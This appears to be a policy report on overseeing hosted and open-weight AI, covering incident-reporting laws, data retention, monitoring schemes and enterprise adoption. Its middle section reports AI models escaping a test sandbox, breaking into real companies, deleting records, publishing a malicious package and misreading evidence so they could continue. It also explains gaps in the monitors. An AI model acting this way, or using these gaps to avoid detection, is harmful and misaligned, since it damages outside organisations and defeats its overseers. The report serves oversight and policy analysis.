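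That ruling does not cover the June order or prove that the Commerce Department had the same motive. The June order followed a specific technical report from Amazon, and the government lifted it once Anthropic responded. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit a release. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell a security measure from a punishment when the order is a secret letter that states no evidence, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may hesitate to criticise the government.

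Anthropic responded to the objection by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for legislation. It concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, but argues that companies could point to a clear standard and courts could enforce it. Such a law could still allow an immediate shutdown in an emergency, provided it required the government to justify the shutdown to a judge within days.

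Any such standard would need a way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A government could then require a fix for low-scoring jailbreaks and reserve recalls for the worst ones. But the scale would affect whether the companies writing it can keep selling their own models, so a government would have reason to check their scores itself.

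Foreign customers would have no vote on an American law, however carefully Congress wrote it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that if the United States acts alone, it may gain leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. If allies switch to models they run themselves, the United States will be able to cut off fewer users, and American providers will see less of how those allies use AI.

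## Incident-reporting laws and the 2026 break-ins during AI tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' computers during security tests. The developers or their partners ran these tests, and no customer was using the models. The cases are still relevant to hosted models because Anthropic had kept records of its tests but took months to notice the break-ins in them. Under US state laws on reporting AI incidents, the reporting deadline starts only once the developer knows about the incident.

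### How the developers found the break-ins

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic started checking its own tests two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and by the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations.

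In each test, Anthropic gave Claude a fictional target and told it to break in and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic also told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for customers.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped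 when it determined that the target was real.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in, and they might never have learned of it without Anthropic's transcripts.

The first search missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the AI agent the company used to search the transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

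Finding the incidents took far longer than reporting them. The earliest of the first three dated from April and went unnoticed for about three to four months, and the January one went unnoticed for at least six. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations after finding the first three incidents, and six days to publish.

Anthropic could search that far back because the records came from its own tests. If customers' agents had carried out the January and April attacks through the API, Anthropic would have deleted any unflagged text under its 30-day limit before anyone searched for it.

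Customers' requests pass through live safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three attacks. But a separate monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Claude's reasoning would have led it to treat the targets as simulated. An automated reviewer can therefore misinterpret even a complete record.

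Anthropic also used the transcripts to revise its explanation. In July, it mainly blamed the faulty set-up. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from different points in the stored transcript, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made little difference to the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed. Anthropic needed the full text for these experiments and could not have run them from billing records or token counts. METR is now investigating independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

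Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. That test gave the model internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

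### What the laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists four kinds. The broadest is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

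Two other kinds of incident must involve death or injury, one caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other by loss of control over the model. The last kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

On Anthropic's account, none of its four break-ins seems to meet this definition, so SB 53 probably did not require the company to report them. Anthropic reported no injuries and no damage anywhere near $1 billion, and it found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. The break-ins would not have been exempt just because they happened during tests, since the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its use.

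A high reporting threshold keeps trivial reports from overwhelming a small state office, but the office may then not hear about smaller failures that could warn of a larger one. Anthropic considers the behaviour in these break-ins more severe than anything it had previously reported about its models, yet California's regulator could have learned of it from a blog post rather than an incident report.

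The EU's threshold is much lower. Its AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the definition sets no minimum sum for property damage.

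The attack by Opus 4.7 might have been reportable, since downloading user data in bulk could breach European data-protection rules if it included Europeans' data. It is less clear whether the EU's reporting duties cover tests of unreleased models. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reads them as applying throughout a model's life, but much of the monitoring these duties require concerns models already on the market.

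### Who must report, and how soon

The state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's rules for models apply to companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the market, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Those companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

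| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must the developer look for incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No explicit duty, but large developers must publish and follow a plan for identifying them |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | As in California |
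| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | As in California, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes |

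All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The final version of New York's law, which the governor signed in March 2026, is closer to California's than earlier drafts were, but it sets a much shorter reporting deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

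When the deadline starts matters more than how long it is. If the January break-in had met California's definition, the 15 days would have started in August, when Anthropic found it. Under the New York and Illinois rules, a developer cannot delay the deadline by withholding a formal conclusion once the facts are clear, but both rules still depend on what the developer has learned. A company that stores a transcript nobody has read has probably not "learned" what is in it. An automated alert that no employee has opened would be a harder case.

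This gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. The state laws counter that indirectly, by requiring a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer that promises regular searches of stored logs in its framework must carry them out, but the laws do not require that promise.

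Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed act, gives auditors access to whatever materials they reasonably need and has them assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore find out whether a company runs the searches it has promised. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

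The public will learn less from the incident reports, because California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information in annual reports due to begin on 1 January 2027. This protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but a company could not use the annual reports to find out that a model had damaged its systems. The state may pass individual incident reports to other government bodies.

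The EU comes closest to requiring developers to search for incidents. Article 55 requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the code that covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, signatories check outside sources such as media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and companies that build on the model how to report problems. This could reveal incidents that a developer would never recognise in its own logs.

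The code's deadlines depend on the harm and start when a developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer then updates it at least every four weeks and submits a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September suggests that allowing an incomplete first report and later updates is sensible, because an accurate explanation can take much longer than any of the first deadlines.

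The developer must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output, which it can do only if those inputs still exist. The code requires signatories to keep the information they gather about incidents for at least five years, but it does not appear to require them to store every customer's requests in case of an incident. According to act legal, the European Commission wants companies to track relevant information continuously because evidence is often scattered or lost by the time they learn of an incident.

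The Commission could not enforce these rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic published its first three cases three days before that date.

A separate EU rule, Article 73, covers *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. It places the duty to report mainly on the company that supplies the whole system, which may not have trained the model inside it. According to Latham & Watkins, that company normally has 15 days to report an incident, ten if someone may have died, and two for the most disruptive incidents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

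### One accident on three routes

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to match its bookings against a warehouse firm's database, which the warehouse firm has let it access. The agent mistakes thousands of older records for duplicates and deletes them. Nobody is hurt, but restoring the records costs the warehouse firm $2 million.

None of the three state laws would require anyone to report this, regardless of how the freight company runs the model. The $2 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a loss above the threshold might not count, because an accidental deletion by an agent with permission to use the database isn't obviously a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. Someone would have to argue that the agent had evaded its user's control, which is plausible if it ignored an instruction but much less so if it misunderstood one.

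In the EU, $2 million might count as serious harm to property. The table is based on the assumption that it does and that the model is capable enough for Article 55 to apply.

| How the freight company runs the model | Who would know what happened | Who must report in the EU | Who has no duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight model through the developer's API | Freight company; developer, if someone alerts it | Developer, once it knows | Freight company |
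| Open-weight model through an inference provider | Freight company; inference provider, if someone alerts it | Developer, once it knows | Freight company and inference provider |
| Open-weight model on the freight company's own machines | Freight company | Developer, once it knows | Freight company, which has the only record of what the agent did |

**Developer's API.** The developer would normally keep the agent's requests and the model's answers for 30 days, including the command to delete the records. It probably wouldn't notice the command, which would look like routine database maintenance, because misuse classifiers are designed to detect attacks. The warehouse firm would see which account had deleted its records and complain to the freight company, which could find the cause in its agent's logs. Neither firm would have to tell the developer. If either did within the 30 days, the developer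 could confirm what had happened and report it. After that, or if the freight company had zero data retention, the developer would have to rely on the freight company's version of events.

**Inference provider.** The inference provider would know who the customer was and how many tokens it had used but, like Fireworks, might not have kept any text. The state laws would not require it to report even a catastrophe, because they apply to companies that train models and it only runs one. In the EU, the duty to report would stay with the developer, which would have neither the requests nor the customer's name. The developer's best chance of finding out would be a news story or a message from one of the two firms, so the code's requirement to check outside sources would matter more here than on the API route. A developer in China that had not signed the code would still have to comply with Article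 55, though European authorities might struggle to enforce it.

If the freight company hosted the model itself, only it could show what the agent did, and only if it had kept logs. The state laws and Article 55 would require the developer to report the incident, not the freight company, but the developer couldn't find out about it on its own. The freight company could still tell the developer or the EU's AI Office voluntarily. But the warehouse firm might be preparing to sue, and a written account of the agent's mistake could help it win. If the deleted records contained personal data, data-protection law might require one of the firms to notify a regulator, but the notice would be about the lost data and might not mention the model.

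If the freight company had instead built a high-risk system, such as an agent to screen job applicants, it could count as the system's supplier under the EU Act, even if it used the agent only for its own hiring. From December 2027, it would then have to report serious incidents itself, whether it rented the model or ran its own copy.

Extending that duty to every business that runs an agent would cover all three routes, but it would lose much of the advantage of regulating only a few developers. Authorities would have to deal with many thousands of businesses, most of which have far less experience than Anthropic in searching logs for signs that a model has done harm.

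## What cloud resale and no-retention contracts hide from the developer

A developer may not see how customers use its closed model, even though the weights stay on its own or its partners' servers. A cloud company may handle all the requests and pass nothing on to the developer, or a contract may stop anyone from storing the requests. The developer can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, but it may be unable to find out what a particular customer did with it.

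### Which company handles the requests

Amazon and Google each sell Claude in two ways, so knowing which cloud a customer uses is not enough to tell who can see its requests. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the services on which Anthropic is the *data processor*, the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf: its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, an "Anthropic managed" version on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and a "Google managed" version, the cloud company is the processor. Two firms using Claude on Google Cloud may therefore have different companies checking their requests.

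Anthropic handles requests to Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself, and OpenAI does not receive the text. According to Microsoft, its systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Large customers that Microsoft manages directly can apply to change this monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stores no prompts and nobody reviews them. Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

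Bedrock's terms changed during 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 went on sale in June, Bedrock customers could use it only under a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days with human review. Yet Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, also from June, told Bedrock customers that the text would stay in their AWS environment. AWS and Anthropic were giving customers contradictory information about where confidential text went. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that the sharing requirement reduced Bedrock to Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

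AWS now keeps the text itself, and promises in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* never to share it with model developers. AWS says Bedrock's automated checks can look for breaches of the developer's usage policy as well as AWS's own. Amazon has the expertise, since its researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. But it sees only its own customers, and the resellers in Anthropic's February report used cloud platforms and Anthropic's API at the same time. Neither company could see all of such a campaign without the other's help.

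The table compares the main routes. EFS stands for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an Anthropic scheme that stores the text in the customer's cloud account, where software can check it but Anthropic's staff cannot read it. "Fable" includes the Mythos models.

| Route | Does the developer handle the text? | Who looks for abuse | How long the text is kept | When people may read it | Who can opt out of storage |
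|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic's API | Yes | Anthropic | 30 days for Fable; up to 2 years if flagged | After a flag | Approved customers; for Fable, through EFS or a temporary exemption |
| OpenAI's API | Yes | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | For safety reviews | Eligible customers, for all models |
| Claude, Amazon Bedrock | No | AWS | 30 days for Fable; nothing for older models | AWS may review Fable text | Automatic for older models; EFS for Fable |
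| Claude, Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Anthropic | 30 days for Fable | After a flag | Approved customers, for older models; EFS for Fable is planned |
| OpenAI models, Microsoft Azure | No | Microsoft | Up to 30 days | After a flag | Managed customers who apply |
| Claude, Google Cloud (Google managed) | No | Google | 30 days for Fable; otherwise Google's terms | Google's terms | Google's terms; EFS for Fable |

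Anthropic's documents differ on how long it keeps text from models other than Fable and Mythos. Its privacy centre gives a 30-day limit for the API, and its console labels 30 days as "standard", but *API and data retention* describes storing no conversation content from these models by default. An investigator could count on a month of stored text only for Fable and Mythos.

No published figure shows how much of businesses' closed-model use runs through clouds. Menlo's survey, for example, divides the market by developer, not by seller. Even a reliable figure would not show how much of that use the developers can see, because that also depends on the version of the service and the customer's contract. Suppose clouds carried 40% of use, half of it on services where the cloud company handles the text. The developers would never see 20% of all use. If a quarter of the remaining 80% had zero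 data retention, they would keep no record of another 20%.

### What zero data retention removes

The live classifiers can block a request even under zero data retention. Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep the text of a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them, as US law requires.

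The no-retention contract does not cover some features. Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It usually does not block customers with zero data retention from using these features, so a programmer could send confidential text into storage without seeing an error message.

A live classifier can examine more than one step of an attack within a conversation, because an agent sends the earlier messages back to the model with each request, but it cannot connect separate conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation might come from an engineer doing routine work.

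A rough calculation shows how much the connection matters. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is five times as likely as an honest user to ask each of a series of suspicious questions. After *n* such questions in separate conversations, the odds that the user is an attacker are about:

5ⁿ / 100,000

In this invented example, the odds that the user is malicious are 1 in 20,000 after one question and about 3.9 to 1 after eight, a probability of roughly 80%. A provider that discards each conversation sees each question alone, so its estimate stays at 1 in 20,000. The formula overstates how fast suspicion should grow because it treats each question as independent evidence, when an honest security tester might ask all eight.

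The provider also cannot search the past traffic of customers with zero data retention for earlier examples when it learns of a new kind of attack. Anthropic found its January break-in in August because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. Without such records, a provider would also have little to put in an incident report, because it might know that a classifier had blocked one request but not what the agent did before or afterwards.

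Customers usually have to ask for zero data retention. Anthropic arranges it through its sales team, separately for each organisation, and OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers. But on Bedrock, zero retention applies automatically to Claude models older than Fable 5, so customers there can keep their text from Anthropic without needing approval.

Limiting the exemption to well-known companies does not remove the risk, because anyone who steals a company's API key also gets its exemption. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen business credentials as a form of misuse that the developer had seen in recent months and that is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

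### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors on every platform. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic predicted the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models.

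Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September. Until EFS was ready, the company offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention with Fable for their own internal applications. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. OpenAI's announcement may have added pressure, but it probably did not prompt EFS. Anthropic had worked on EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, which would have taken longer than the 13 days between the two announcements.

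Anthropic reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that store their data, but it does not say how many refused to use them. Fable 5 sold well on Vercel's gateway in July, when the data retention rule was in force, so the rule did not deter every customer.

The objectors had good reasons. Professional rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or a bank's non-public information, and a reviewer at Anthropic would be an outsider, however carefully chosen. A law firm that exposes a client's documents to outsiders may weaken its claim that they are privileged, and a company can lose trade-secret protection if it does not take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A business that adds another supplier to store its data may also have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts.

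Confidentiality does not always require deletion. For US customers subject to the health-privacy law HIPAA, Anthropic offers an arrangement under which Anthropic can store patient data, with encryption, access controls and a log of who viewed it. The API rejects most requests that use features outside the agreement, so a hospital is better protected against using such a feature by mistake than a company with zero data retention.

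### Monitoring text that the provider's staff cannot read

EFS went into public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that prompts and answers go to storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. Automated systems check this text for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop hacking tools or signs of a stolen key. If they find one, they create a "safety case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it and investigates using its own records. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring as well, so Anthropic neither sees the text nor operates the system that checks it.

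OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also keeps the text away from its staff, but OpenAI receives an alert with the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the text to appeal. In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September.

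The difference matters most when the customer is dishonest. Alerting a bank makes sense when a thief has stolen its key or an agent is breaking into its database, because the bank wants to stop them. Alerting the customer does no good if the customer is running the attack or the employee who reads the alerts is involved. OpenAI's design handles those cases better, though an honest security firm might have to reveal a client's secrets to clear its name. Anthropic can reduce the risk by choosing carefully which customers qualify, and its live classifiers still apply.

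Resale can further separate the developer from the user. Anthropic lets some companies that build products on Claude offer zero data retention to their own business customers. Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent, expects EFS to keep both its customers' data and their identities with Cognition. Anthropic would then have to rely on Cognition to know who was using the model.

Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, welcomed the scheme because the bank keeps its logs under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection. His praise is weak evidence of what other banks think, because Anthropic published it in its announcement and Wells Fargo had helped design the scheme. Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy does not eliminate it. The objection is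 fair because hackers and courts can obtain the customer's copy just as they can obtain one held by the provider.

Customers who use EFS also pay their cloud company for the storage, and on Anthropic's own API they cannot submit new batch jobs or run Anthropic's hosted agents.

### Confidential computing

Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored text, but a model normally needs readable text while it runs. With EFS and Private Safety Processing, the customer must therefore trust the provider's assurance that only software reads that text. *Confidential computing* would replace part of that trust with a hardware check. The processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks everyone else, including the company that owns the machine, from reading it.

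*Remote attestation* lets the customer check which program is running inside. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's software sends its encrypted request only if the fingerprint matches that of an approved version. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the software. *Homomorphic encryption* goes further by keeping the text encrypted even while the computer works on it, but it has been far too slow for large models.

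Nvidia has built confidential computing into its leading AI chips since the H100. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service that uses attestation to protect AI requests sent from its customers' devices. Combining confidential computing with safety monitoring is at an earlier stage. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali calls it an open area of exploration. The August and September announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention attestation.

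Tetali argues that such systems can support strong safety checks without routine human access. One way would be to run the classifier inside the protected memory, where it could read the text but send out only a short alert. An alert that gave one of eight categories and one of four severity levels would have 32 possible values, or five bits of information. Staff could learn almost nothing about the customer's business from it, but they also could not tell a penetration tester from a thief, so they would need the customer's help to investigate.

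Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems. Updates are difficult because any change to the classifier changes the fingerprint, and someone has to approve the new version before customers' software will accept it. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic added a classifier for every user at once. If each bank had to inspect the new version first, some would run the old one for longer or lose access while they waited. But attestation could also let a regulator confirm, without reading any customer's text, that a provider was running the safety checks it had promised.

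## AT&amp;T's move to open-weight models

A business that wants to keep its text away from an AI developer can also switch to a model it can run itself. AT&T, the American telecoms company, is doing this for much of its AI work, mainly to save money. It uses an average of 45 billion tokens a day, according to *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026). By October, about 40% of its AI work ran on open-weight models, and it planned to reach 70% within a year, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting.

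AT&T's executives have given varying accounts of the company's open-weight share and its 70% target. Tan (2026), in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, reports that the share rose from 20% in May to 40% by September. On 12 August, Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put it at about 25% of all the company's AI use. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) gave 40%, but only of employees' queries, so the two figures probably measure different things. PYMNTS also gives a vaguer date for the target, "in the coming years". AT&T is clearly moving toward open-weight models, but it has not yet reached 70%.

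AT&T is also sending closed models more text than before. It used about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*. If 40% of its 45 billion daily tokens now go to open-weight models, the other 27 billion go to closed ones, more than three times its 2025 total. If the open-weight share were 70%, closed models would still receive 13.5 billion.

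Mark Austin, a vice-president in AT&T's data office, told Fierce Network that costs had stayed roughly flat during this growth. The average cost per token must therefore have fallen by about 82% (1 − 8/45), close to the saving of up to 80% that Markus described to Tan. The switch to open-weight models probably explains only part of this. If the tasks that moved had an average cost per token, moving 40% of tokens could save at most 40%, even if the new models were free. AT&T also cuts costs by sending easy requests to cheaper models of any kind and reusing cached text.

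The table shows how such a switch changes the spending of a firm that buys 100 tokens. The assumed prices are $1 per open-weight token and $8 per closed one, roughly the ratio on the gateways.

| Tokens moved to open-weight models | Spent on open-weight models | Spent on closed models | Closed models' share of spending | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $800 | 100% | none |
| 40 | $40 | $480 | 92% | 35% |
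| 70 | $70 | $240 | 77% | 61% |

A firm that reached AT&T's target at these prices would still spend about 77% of its AI budget on closed models. The developers of those models would lose most of their revenue from the firm but keep the work for which it was willing to pay eight times as much.

### Where AT&T's models run

AT&T appears to run models on both its own machines and rented ones. Markus writes that the company's specialised models can run "either on premises or in the cloud". He told Dow Jones that running open models in AT&T's own data centres cuts costs further, and that the company would probably use a mix of cloud-hosted models and its own hardware in future. AT&T's *router*, the software that chooses a model for each request, compares prices across different clouds, so at least some of the models run in the cloud. AT&T's executives have not said how the 40% divides between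 the company's own machines and the cloud.

AT&T has also built its own models. It made OTel 2.0 by further training Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on telecoms material, using dedicated chips rented through Microsoft's cloud. Because AT&T holds the weights, it can run the model elsewhere.

For oversight, the division matters more than the 40%, because only AT&T can read what its agents do on its own hardware. AT&T is well placed to record what they do because its router handles requests for both open and closed models. The router could log a task that moves between several suppliers, while each supplier would see only its own part.

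AT&T has moved some important work to open models. They now do all of its summarising of customer service calls and help manage its network, where agents built on OTel look for the causes of faults. Dow Jones does not describe the agents as making repairs by themselves, and a wrong diagnosis does less damage than a wrong command. But if the agents did cause a failure, no AI company would have logs of it.

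### Price, data and dependence

Tinder, the dating app, turned to open-weight models for the same reason as AT&T. In January, it expected to spend about $1 million on AI for the year, but by July the projected yearly bill had reached $10 million. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise, and Tinder began sending some of its ordinary users' requests to open-weight models. Kuruvila thinks that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. An open-weight model that matches today's closed models would therefore be good enough for those tasks, even if later closed models are better.

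Other companies want to control where their data goes. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, has built an internal chat system on open-weight models. It still uses closed models for less sensitive tasks, but sends some internal data only to models on private infrastructure. Markus gave Dow Jones a similar reason. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data, but some companies do not consider that promise enough.

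A company's reason for adopting open-weight models affects how much an outsider can still see of its AI use. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, said the businesses most interested in open models are regulated ones that need to keep data on their own premises and ones that have finished experimenting and want to cut costs. A company that wants to cut costs can get most of the savings by renting an open-weight model from an inference provider. A regulated business, such as a bank or hospital, is more likely to run the model itself.

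Open-weight models also appeal to AT&T because it can customise them. Austin said most large models did not know enough about telecoms to get things right. OTel 2.0 started from a version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up the weights. AT&T trained it on 400 billion tokens of telecoms text, according to Powell in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*. On some tasks, AT&T's tuned models match or beat closed ones, and AT&T can keep using them whatever happens to the original supplier.

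Markus also told Dow Jones that he did not want AT&T to be "beholden to any one solution". A supplier can raise its prices or, as the June order showed, lose the right to serve a customer overnight. Fitz Nowlan, a vice-president at the software company SmartBear, worries that an AI developer could launch a product that competes with his company's.

### What holds companies back

Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, has mostly stayed with models from Anthropic and Amazon. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, told Kulp that the company was exploring open-weight models and might later use them for simple tasks, partly to protect itself against changes in token prices. For now, it prefers the frontier models.

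Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to many models, told Tan that closed models remain best for demanding tasks such as coding and making images or video. AT&T's router starts some tasks on an open model and moves them to a premium one when necessary. AT&T tests its routing on thousands of sample tasks. PYMNTS reported that routing cut costs by as much as 56% and lowered quality by 2% in coding and some other advanced work.

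A company needs engineers to set this up. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that the first decisions are which model to use, how to host it and which tasks to start with. The company then has to test the model thoroughly, because it cannot inspect the training data. It also has to check the download for malware.

Switching can even cost more in the short run. Austin pointed out that a model can reread cached text for a tenth of the normal price, but that changing models loses the cache. Suppose an agent with a long history on a closed model moves to one that costs an eighth as much per fresh token. The new model has to read the whole history without a cache, which costs 12.5% of the closed model's full price, compared with 10% for staying. The move saves money only if the agent has enough work left to do.

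Many American companies also distrust Chinese models. AT&T studies them but told Tan that it does not use them. It relies on American models such as Gemma, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. Kaur said Chinese models tend to perform better but was unsure about offering them to Tanium's customers. Nowlan was less concerned, because political bias in a model would probably not affect the technical steps SmartBear wants to automate.

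These obstacles may explain why AT&T is still unusual. Scott Likens, PwC's global chief AI engineer, told Kulp in August that open-weight models were among the top subjects clients raised, but that he did not yet see companies using them at scale. The research firm Gartner expects open models to support more than half of business uses within two years, up from less than a tenth.

### How far open-weight models lag

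Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index designed to compare models over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. The table gives each model's lag on the day its weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag at release |
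|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | US | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | China | 95 days |
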